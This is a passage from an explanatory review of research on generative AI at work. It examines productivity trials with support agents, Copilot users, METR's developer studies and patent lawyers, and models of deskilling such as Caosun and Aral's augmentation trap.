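Brynjolfsson and colleagues used comparisons of this kind and found that the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. A cruder comparison that ignored differences between agents gave 24%. More than a third of that apparent gain therefore came from which agents had the assistant and how long they had been in the job.

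The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same until the records ended. Managers may have given the assistant to stronger agents first, but the estimates were no smaller when based on the date each agent's team first got access.

### A head start for new agents

The assistant might only have taught new agents what they would soon have learned anyway. In that case, colleagues without it would catch up and the gain would disappear.

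| When agents got the assistant | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Never | About 1.8 at the start, about 2.5 after 8 to 10 months |
| On joining | About 1.8 at the start, 2.5 after 2 months, more than 3 after 5 months |
| In their fifth month | The same early progress as agents who never had it, then faster improvement |

Customer-support agents who had the assistant from the start were solving more problems after five months than agents without it were after ten. But these were different groups of people, and customer-support agents often leave their jobs. Fewer new agents quit when they had the assistant. If weaker agents are the most likely to quit, the group without the assistant would have lost more of them, which would raise that group's average and make the assistant's benefit look smaller.

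By contrast, agents who had already worked there for more than a year solved no more problems per hour with the assistant than without it. An agent's gain may therefore shrink as she becomes experienced. The company's gain can still last, because it keeps hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year.

### What happened when the assistant failed

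The assistant occasionally stopped giving suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. One outage began when an engineer crashed the system during a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to get a rough measure of performance without the assistant.

During outages, when the assistant showed no suggestions, agents who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests they had not only been relying on the assistant, since they would then have slowed to their old speed or below it. Agents who had used it for one month worked at close to their old speed. The improvement during outages appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

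So some of the gain probably came from what the agents had learned and retained. How much is uncertain because outages were rare. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before, while chats with the assistant working were only 10–15% shorter. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably easier or different in some other way. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

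Agents also followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time. They followed 38% on average. The most reluctant third followed fewer than 20% at first, but after five months their rate had risen by more than half.

### Why the best workers may lose

The least skilled fifth of these agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. This makes sense if the assistant mainly passes on what the best agents already know.

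In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss among top performers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

On average, agents with access identified the problem 8% faster and finished chats 1% faster. Customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before, so the assistant seems to have made the service more pleasant without solving more problems. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges had not changed, and the assistant could offer customers only what those rules allowed.

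The effects varied widely among agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top fifth also came back more often, by 0.9 percentage points. The tendency of unusually high ratings to fall the next month by chance can't explain the difference, because it should affect top agents without the assistant equally. The effects are surprisingly large for a tool that shortened the average chat by about six seconds, so I trust their direction more than their size.

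Top agents used the assistant least, in 18% of chats compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, so blind reliance is an unlikely explanation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents managed several customers at once. Agents handle between two and three chats at a time, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

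A four-week trial is too short to show whether top agents would have adjusted. Use of the assistant rose steadily during the trial, mainly because agents sent more of its suggestions unedited. At the American company, top agents also followed more suggestions over the months, even though the quality of their chats had slipped a little. One possible reason is that part of their pay depended on targets such as chats handled per hour.

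### Less email, the same meetings

Support agents do one kind of work all day, but *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with office workers in many occupations. It included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

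Access to Copilot cut the time people spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, from about 11.7 hours. This average includes people who rarely opened Copilot. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

The larger figure, 3.6 hours, is correct only if the whole saving came from regular users. The researchers essentially divide the average saving of 1.3 hours by the extra share of workers who became regular users because they had access. That share must have been about 36%, since 1.3 / 0.36 is about 3.6. If occasional users also saved some time, the true figure for regular users is lower than 3.6 hours.

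Workers also finished documents somewhat faster, though the evidence for this is weaker. They spent as long in meetings as before, and did not write significantly more documents or spend significantly more time in Word. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people had not taken on new responsibilities. However, they could see only which programs people used and for how long, so they might not have noticed if an employee had started writing quite different documents.

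Workers with Copilot saved time without neglecting their messages. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, found that they replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. Regular users also grouped their email into fewer blocks. This gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time, though what they produced in those hours is unknown.

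Weekly use of Copilot fell from 55% of workers with access in the first week to about 37% in the last two months. Early on, some workers were probably just trying it out, and some firms held training sessions. Use also varied widely by firm, with the average worker using Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another.

Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people can change on their own. An employee can answer email differently without asking anyone, but she can't shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a whole department has it.

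### Developers who were slower than they thought

One trial found no productivity gain from AI among experienced programmers. METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. They listed the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

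Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had shortened them by about 20%.

If people can't tell whether a tool is making them faster, asking them a year later whether it still helps won't settle whether the gains have lasted.

Critics disagreed about whether the developers had enough experience with the tool. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and more than half had never used it before. In a blog post about the trial, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI tools take a long time to master and that the developers slowed down because they were still learning. If he is right, the 19% slowdown reflects an early stage of learning and should turn into a gain with practice.

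The trial offers only slight support for this. Among developers with up to 50 hours of experience with Cursor, more experience did not clearly reduce the slowdown. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, but one person may be faster for many reasons. Nearly all the developers had also used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, so they were not new to AI. Another explanation for the slowdown is that they knew their own projects so well that AI had little to add, as with the best support agents.

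### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
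| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

A negative number means developers were faster with AI, but METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the result for the original developers as essentially unchanged, apparently because of a misreading of −18% as another slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that made the opposite mistake of presenting the 18% as an established gain. Both later confidence intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

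The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have barred them from using it on half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

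In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six take 90 minutes and four take 30, so AI cuts her average time by 34%. If she withholds from the trial three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining seven take about 81 minutes on average, and the measured cut is only 19%. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the real gain.

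Some developers also did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, and could not say how long each task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's concern, since developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. But the analysis can't include the tasks they never submitted.

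The change from +19% to −18% doesn't isolate the effect of practice. The returning developers had more experience, but they also had better tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Only ten of the original sixteen came back, and they may have been the ones with a particular view of AI. The new developers had a smaller gain than the returning ones, but this comparison doesn't isolate practice either. They were new to METR's trials but not necessarily to AI, they worked on a wider range of projects, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

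Between February and April 2026, METR followed up with a survey that asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, though her project hardly needs one.

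Respondents also thought their gain was growing. The median answers were that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and would make it 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR's original trial was running in March 2025, and the developers in it also believed AI was helping them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

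### Two years of typing and 13 months of sprints

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusals, because nobody has to give up AI. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains' programming software. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it.

| Average change per month, October 2022 to September 2024 | AI users | Non-users |
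|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Switches back to the programming window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

By the end of the two years, the average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, compared with about 1,700 more for the average non-user. AI users also made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users.

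It is hard to say whether any of this is a gain in productivity, because more typing may mean more finished work or more time spent rewriting what the AI produced. The AI users were already more active at the start, and Sergeyuk and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the differences. They chose the AI users by their activity in the last seven months, which left out anyone who had tried the assistant and given up. Some of the "non-users" may have been using ChatGPT in a browser. The researchers also fitted one straight line to each group over the whole period, so we can't tell from the trends whether the changes sped up or levelled off.

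Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, used a measure closer to finished work. They studied 21 developers on three projects at a consulting firm, before and after the firm introduced GitHub Copilot and an internal chatbot. The developers worked in sprints, fixed periods of two or three weeks, and estimated the size of each job in "story points".

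Tomaz and colleagues' main result is a 59% rise in completed story points, from 281 to 447, with no significant change in lines of code. They conclude that AI made each line more valuable. But the 59% comes from only one of the three projects. Developers on that project also planned far more work after the change, going from 447 points to 1,155, so the share they completed fell from 63% to 39%. Story points are the developers' own estimates, and if they began giving the same job more points, the total would rise without any extra work.

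The study lasted about 13 months, but no team contributed more than about five months of data after getting the tools. Tomaz and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for something new may have inflated the developers' ratings of the tools, and that the developers may have become more productive simply by getting to know their projects better. The study had no comparison team without AI to test either possibility. Serious code problems fell on two projects and rose on the third.

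### Practice, novelty, better models and bottlenecks

A productivity gain that looks steady may result from several changes that cancel out. Practice can increase the gain while fading enthusiasm reduces it, or a better model can make up for work piling up elsewhere.

The best evidence that people improve with practice comes from the American support agents, who gradually became faster even when the assistant was down. Updates to the assistant probably don't explain their progress. Agents who joined the rollout later started with a more recent version, but they gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had in theirs.

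Most of the change between METR's two trials of programmers is more likely due to better models than to practice, because coding tools improved so much in 2025. If so, an employer could see gains grow every year even if its staff learned little about how to use AI.

Fading novelty could explain the fall in Copilot use from 55% to 37%, but some people may also have stopped because they found that Copilot didn't suit their work, in which case their employers lose nothing. The support agents' average gain did not fall after the first month, so novelty can't have accounted for much of it.

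Bottlenecks limit how much even a much better model can save. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the time for the whole job is:

new time = old time × ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose the insurance analyst's weekly report takes 120 minutes, with half spent on drafting and half on collecting figures and answering her manager's questions.

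| Drafting speed | Time for the whole report |
|---|---|
| As before | 120 minutes |
| Twice as fast | 90 minutes |
| Four times as fast | 75 minutes |
| Ten times as fast | 66 minutes |

Suppose an analyst spends an hour drafting a report and another hour on the rest of the work. Doubling her drafting speed saves 30 minutes, and doubling it again saves only 15. However good the model becomes, the report will take at least an hour until the rest of the work changes. Her faster drafting may also create work for other people. If the drafts contain more mistakes and her manager spends 15 extra minutes on each one, the firm loses half of the first 30-minute saving, though the analyst's own records still show all of it.

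Something like this may be happening in software. *Vibe Coding* describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Without a comparison group, the data can't show how much of this AI caused. But they fit the formula, since developers who write code faster send more of it to reviewers, who have no more time than before.

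Savings across the wider workforce also look modest. Workers in several countries report saving a few per cent of their working hours, according to *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency. The 1.3 hours saved in the Copilot experiment is similar, at about 3% of a 40-hour week. Employers benefit only if workers use the saved time for something worthwhile.

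## What happens to people's own skills?

Most productivity studies measured people while they had the AI, so they reveal little about how people perform without it. Researchers were briefly able to observe the American support agents working without AI during outages, and other researchers have taken the AI away on purpose.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, in which a beginner never becomes good at the job. An insurance analyst who had written claims reports for ten years would be deskilled if she left them to a chatbot and forgot how to write them. A trainee who used the chatbot from her first day might never learn how.

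People can perform worse without AI even if they haven't lost any skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, mention a study in which AI let non-technical consultants do data-science tasks they couldn't do before. The consultants could no longer do these tasks once they lost access, so the study's researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

### Three months with an AI drafting tool

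The most informative trial lasting several months involved patent lawyers. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers reported it in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026). A patent application describes an invention and includes claims that define the protection its owner wants. Small differences in wording can change what the patent covers, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that will stand up in court.

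*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly did patent work for Google, and 11 took part. They randomly assigned 90 of the 133 lawyers to use InFlow, a then-unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, add text that fitted the context, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 used their usual legal tools until the trial ended.

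| Timing | Task | Who could use AI | Finished, with InFlow | Finished, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About day 10 | Draft part of a patent from an inventor's notes | The InFlow group | 70 of 90 | 35 of 43 |
| About day 90 | Draft part of a patent for a different invention | The InFlow group | 67 of 90 | 31 of 43 |
| About day 90 | Correct a draft full of errors | Nobody | 62 of 90 | 29 of 43 |

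For the unaided task, lawyers marked up a faulty draft and commented on its strengths and weaknesses. Lawyers in such reviews look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent's protection unnecessarily. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used InFlow.

Lawyers with InFlow wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The 10-day gain was equivalent to moving up about 10 percentile points and was larger among juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience).

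In the unaided review, however, senior lawyers who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but their scores varied more, with more strong results and more weak ones.

The small rise from 0.34 to 0.38 doesn't show that lawyers got better at using the tool. The second drafting task was harder than the first, and Google updated InFlow several times during the trial, including the model behind its chat.

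Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He thinks only lawyers who already understood the foundations of the work could improve their underlying skills. This is plausible. If InFlow suggests a claim that is too narrow, a senior lawyer may notice and think about how to fix it, while a junior may accept the claim without realising there was anything to decide.

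### Seven junior lawyers without the tool

The evidence about juniors is much weaker than the headline suggests. Only 24 juniors completed the unaided review, and just seven of them were in the group without InFlow. If scores in both groups vary by about one standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45

The 95% margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so even with an average difference of zero, juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost as much. The spread of scores is also hard to compare when one group has seven people.

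The same rough calculation for the 67 seniors gives a margin of about 0.5, so their gain of 0.45 is uncertain too. Adjusting for differences between lawyers could narrow both margins. But the trial is better evidence that three months of AI use did not seriously damage experienced lawyers' judgement than evidence that only seniors learn.

Almost a third of the lawyers did not finish the unaided review, 31% in the group with InFlow and 33% in the group without it. The similar rates are reassuring, but the lawyers who dropped out could still have differed between the groups, for example if struggling juniors were more likely to leave one group than the other.

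The time limit may also have favoured the lawyers with InFlow. They had four hours in total for the second draft and the unaided review. If InFlow helped them finish the draft sooner, they had more time and energy left for the review. Some of the seniors' advantage could then have come from using AI earlier that day.

The researchers had planned a larger trial. The public registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants and included review tasks soon after the start and three months later. The trial as reported had only one review task, at the end, so it could not measure how much each lawyer's unaided reviewing had changed. It relied on random assignment to make the groups alike at the start, which is less dependable with seven people than with seventy.

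The registration also did not specify the cutoff in years between juniors and seniors. The researchers used seven years because Google's in-house lawyers told them this was common practice. There were so few juniors that moving the cutoff by a year or two might change the result.

Google ran the trial and paid for it, and six of the seven authors worked there. Google was also a client of the law firms. According to Lichtenberg, MIT's human-subjects committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research, while Google described the paper as independent work that Autor did during his fellowship there. The registration lists Google's "product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the other.

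The graders were independent and didn't know who had used InFlow, which limited Google's influence on the scores, though Google's lawyers helped write the grading criteria. The finding about juniors also doesn't make the tool look good.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested what happens when programmers learn something new with an AI's help. They recruited 52 software engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

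The engineers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a gap of 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical engineer with AI. Working out why the code had failed seems to have taught people how Trio works. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 engineers ran out of time before finishing the second task.

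The experiment lasted about an hour, and the engineers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it again the following week. But deadlines at work can create the same pressure to work fast, and the engineers who relied on AI most heavily may not have noticed they were learning less until they took the quiz.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar result from a larger trial in school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during practice. These students did 48% better in practice than those without access, but 17% worse in the later unaided exam.

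### Giving up after ten minutes of help

People may also try less hard after using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

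| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before getting any help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping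 could have been due to chance.

The people without AI had also just practised on the earlier problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Some of their advantage must have come from this practice, so the AI users may not have become worse at fractions than when they arrived.

Missed practice explains less of the skipping, because participants who couldn't solve a problem could still enter any answer without a penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. Participants may instead have been annoyed to lose the sidebar and seen little point in continuing, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

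These experiments tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Other evidence suggests that some learning losses last longer. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a trial by Barcaui in which students who had learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who had learned without it.

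### Can experts lose a skill they already had?

Evidence about beginners who miss practice is a poor guide to experts, who have already practised for years. The best-known study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after.

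Budzyń and colleagues observed detection before and after the AI arrived but had no similar centres without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed over those months could have lowered detection. Scientific American presented the study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, which is one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues, who share the concern about deskilling, describe the evidence as correlational.

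One objection is that the doctors were busier. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more growths. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. An AI designed to help find growths should have raised the rate. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for the loss, or something besides the AI had reduced detection in all the examinations. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

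Caosun and Aral cite a longer study by Ehsan and colleagues (2026), which followed cancer specialists for a year. AI support made the specialists more productive at first, but their expert judgement gradually worsened, which the researchers called "intuition rust". If this is common, a three-month trial like the one with patent lawyers may be too short to reveal it.

### When people do better afterwards

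AI can also improve later work done without it. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota Law School discussed one such trial. He and his colleagues studied how law students used AI to combine legal materials, apply legal rules and revise their analysis. To the researchers' surprise, students who had used AI early in the process did better later, even after losing access to it.

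AI may have helped these students understand the materials, which left them better prepared for the work that followed. That is a real benefit, but their general legal reasoning may not have improved. They could understand one set of court decisions better and still be no better at interpreting a new set alone. To find out, the researchers would have to test the students later on an unrelated legal problem.

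The interview also covers the risks of using AI for revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* says the study's finding applies to certain tasks and that harm might still appear with longer use. Its writer had commented on a draft of the study.

The construction-engineering trial also found that students could learn more with AI, at least when they had a framework for prompting it.

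Chess players have had powerful AI opponents and advisers for decades. Riedl and Bogert studied players on a large online chess site and found that they improved when they studied AI feedback on games they had lost, but not on games they had won. Players chose which games to review, so those who studied their losses may have been more ambitious to begin with. The finding still makes sense, because a lost game is more likely to contain a mistake that the player doesn't understand.

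These players also made their own decisions before the AI helped them. A chess player reviewing a lost game, for example, has already chosen every move, whereas Liu's participants could ask for the answer before thinking about the problem.

### The augmentation trap

Suppose AI does wear away people's skills. An employer might still choose to use it, even knowing that staff would eventually produce less than before. Caosun and Aral built a mathematical model of this choice. A worker's output at any moment is:

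output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

Here S is the worker's skill, which is also what she would produce without AI, and u is how much she uses AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (for everything). The first part of the formula is her own work, which shrinks as she uses AI more, and the second part is what she gains from AI. The term α is what AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution depends on her skill. The term γ makes each further use of AI less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

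When the work is filling in a standard report, AI contributes a lot by itself, so α is high and β is low. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high β, because AI is useful mainly to someone who knows what to ask.

Skill changes over time according to a second formula:

rate of change of S = κ × (M × (1 − u) − S)

M is the most skill the worker could have, and κ sets how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill stops changing when it reaches M × (1 − u). If she uses AI for half her work (u = 0.5), she ends up with half her potential skill.

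In the simplest version of the model, β equals 1, so AI adds the same amount to a beginner's output as to an expert's. The best level of use is then:

u = (α − κ × M / (δ + κ)) / (2 × γ)

δ measures how impatient the decision-maker is. Someone with a high δ cares much more about this year's output than about output in ten years, so she chooses more AI and gives less weight to the resulting loss of skill.

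The following example uses values from one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations (M = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3) and sets α to 1. The insurance analyst starts at her maximum skill, and her output without AI is set at 100. In one case, she decides how much to use AI and has a long career in mind (δ = 0.1). In the other, her manager decides and cares mostly about the next few reports (δ = 0.5).

| | Analyst decides | Manager decides |
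|---|---|---|
| Use of AI (u) | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at the start | 111 | 121 |
| Skill in the long run | 88 | 69 |
| Output in the long run | 98 | 90 |

In both cases output jumps at first and ends up below 100. Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*. Accepting it can be sensible, because the extra output comes early. When the analyst decides for herself, the whole stream of output is worth about 1.6% more to her than if she had never used AI, even though she produces less in the end.

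When her manager decides, the whole stream is worth about 2% less to her than if she had never used AI. This is the *augmentation trap*, in which AI leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime. It can also happen when the manager is patient but ignores what the worker's skill is worth to her elsewhere. The analyst may need that skill for her next job, but her current employer gains nothing from that.

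The trap doesn't affect every use of AI. With the analyst's own patience and the other values above, any α above 1.25 makes her better off even in the long run, because AI's contribution more than replaces her lost skill. At an α of 0.75 or below, she wouldn't use it at all.

The model can also produce a split between experts and beginners like the one Autor described. When AI's contribution depends little on the user's skill, an expert who uses it gives up a lot of good work she could have done herself, so she uses it sparingly and keeps practising. A beginner gives up very little, so she relies on AI for nearly everything and never learns. Caosun and Aral find that in some cases experienced workers reach their full potential while less experienced ones end up with no skill.

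### What the model assumes

In the model, using AI always displaces practice and never teaches the worker anything, so an expert can at best keep her skill. In the lawyers' trial, however, the senior lawyers who used AI appeared to become better reviewers than colleagues without it. If that gain is real, the model's formula for skill omits the learning that can come from using AI.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) makes a similar assumption in another model. It treats AI and a person's own effort as perfect substitutes, so people with more AI necessarily put in less effort and lose skill. Whether their productivity eventually falls depends partly on how quickly they forget, and the decline disappears if they hardly forget at all. Researchers have to measure the rate of forgetting for each job, and the Polish study is too uncertain to provide it for colonoscopy.

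*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) allows people to learn from AI if they stay involved. A worker who leaves a task to AI loses skill, but one who stays engaged learns both from the cases that AI handles well and from those in which it fails and she has to take over. In one period, a fully engaged worker closes this share of the gap between her skill and the benchmark:

share of gap closed = φ × π × (1 − π)

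Here π is the chance that AI works and φ is how readily she learns. She learns most when AI works half the time, because she sees good examples and also practices on her own. When it works 90% of the time, she learns about a third as much, and at 99% about 4% as much. A more reliable AI could therefore mean that even a conscientious worker learns less, unless her employer arranges other practice.

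Managers would find it hard to spot the trap from ordinary records, because output rises at first whether or not skill is falling. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that the problem is worse when a whole generation of staff stops learning, since the loss shows up in no individual's output. A firm may discover it only when senior staff retire and nobody is ready to replace them.

### Expertise, effort and the kind of help

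Even experienced people can learn less when they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, at every level of experience, engineers who had used AI scored lower on average than those who hadn't, including among those with seven or more years of programming. All of them were new to Trio, so their years of programming gave them little basis for judging the AI's code. An expert may therefore keep learning when she uses AI for work she knows well, but learn very little when she uses it for something new, as when a veteran insurance analyst asks a chatbot to write her first database query.

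Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how the engineers used AI, and found six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
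| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. But the table suggests that time alone doesn't lead to learning, because the slowest group scored worst. Engineers who retyped the AI's code by hand also took longer than those who pasted it, and learned no more. Learning seems to depend on whether a person works out why the answer is right.

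Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in their second experiment on fractions. Participants who said they had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who never had access to AI. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test. But participants who had access to GPT-5 and chose not to use it did best, solving 89%, which suggests that the groups also differed in determination or ability.

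Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because participants can't choose it. Bastani and colleagues gave some students a version of GPT-4 that acted more like a tutor, which partly prevented the harm that unrestricted access caused. The randomly assigned framework in the construction trial also made a large difference.

The evidence that the kind of help matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for expertise or effort, because the lawyers already had their experience and the engineers chose how hard to think. The kind of help is also the easiest of the three for an employer to change. Although a firm can't give a trainee seven years' experience, it can ask her to write her own draft before she sees the chatbot's.

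## How are AI systems adapted to their users?

A chatbot's answer depends on its *prompt*, the text it receives, and its *weights*, the numbers inside the model that were set by training. A developer can adapt the chatbot to a user by changing either one.

| Mechanism | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The prompt | Until the user starts a new chat |
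| User instructions | The prompt in every chat | Until the user edits them |
| Memory | The prompt, when the product finds something relevant | Until someone updates or deletes the stored information |
| Training on one user's data | Weights that serve only that user | Until the next training run |
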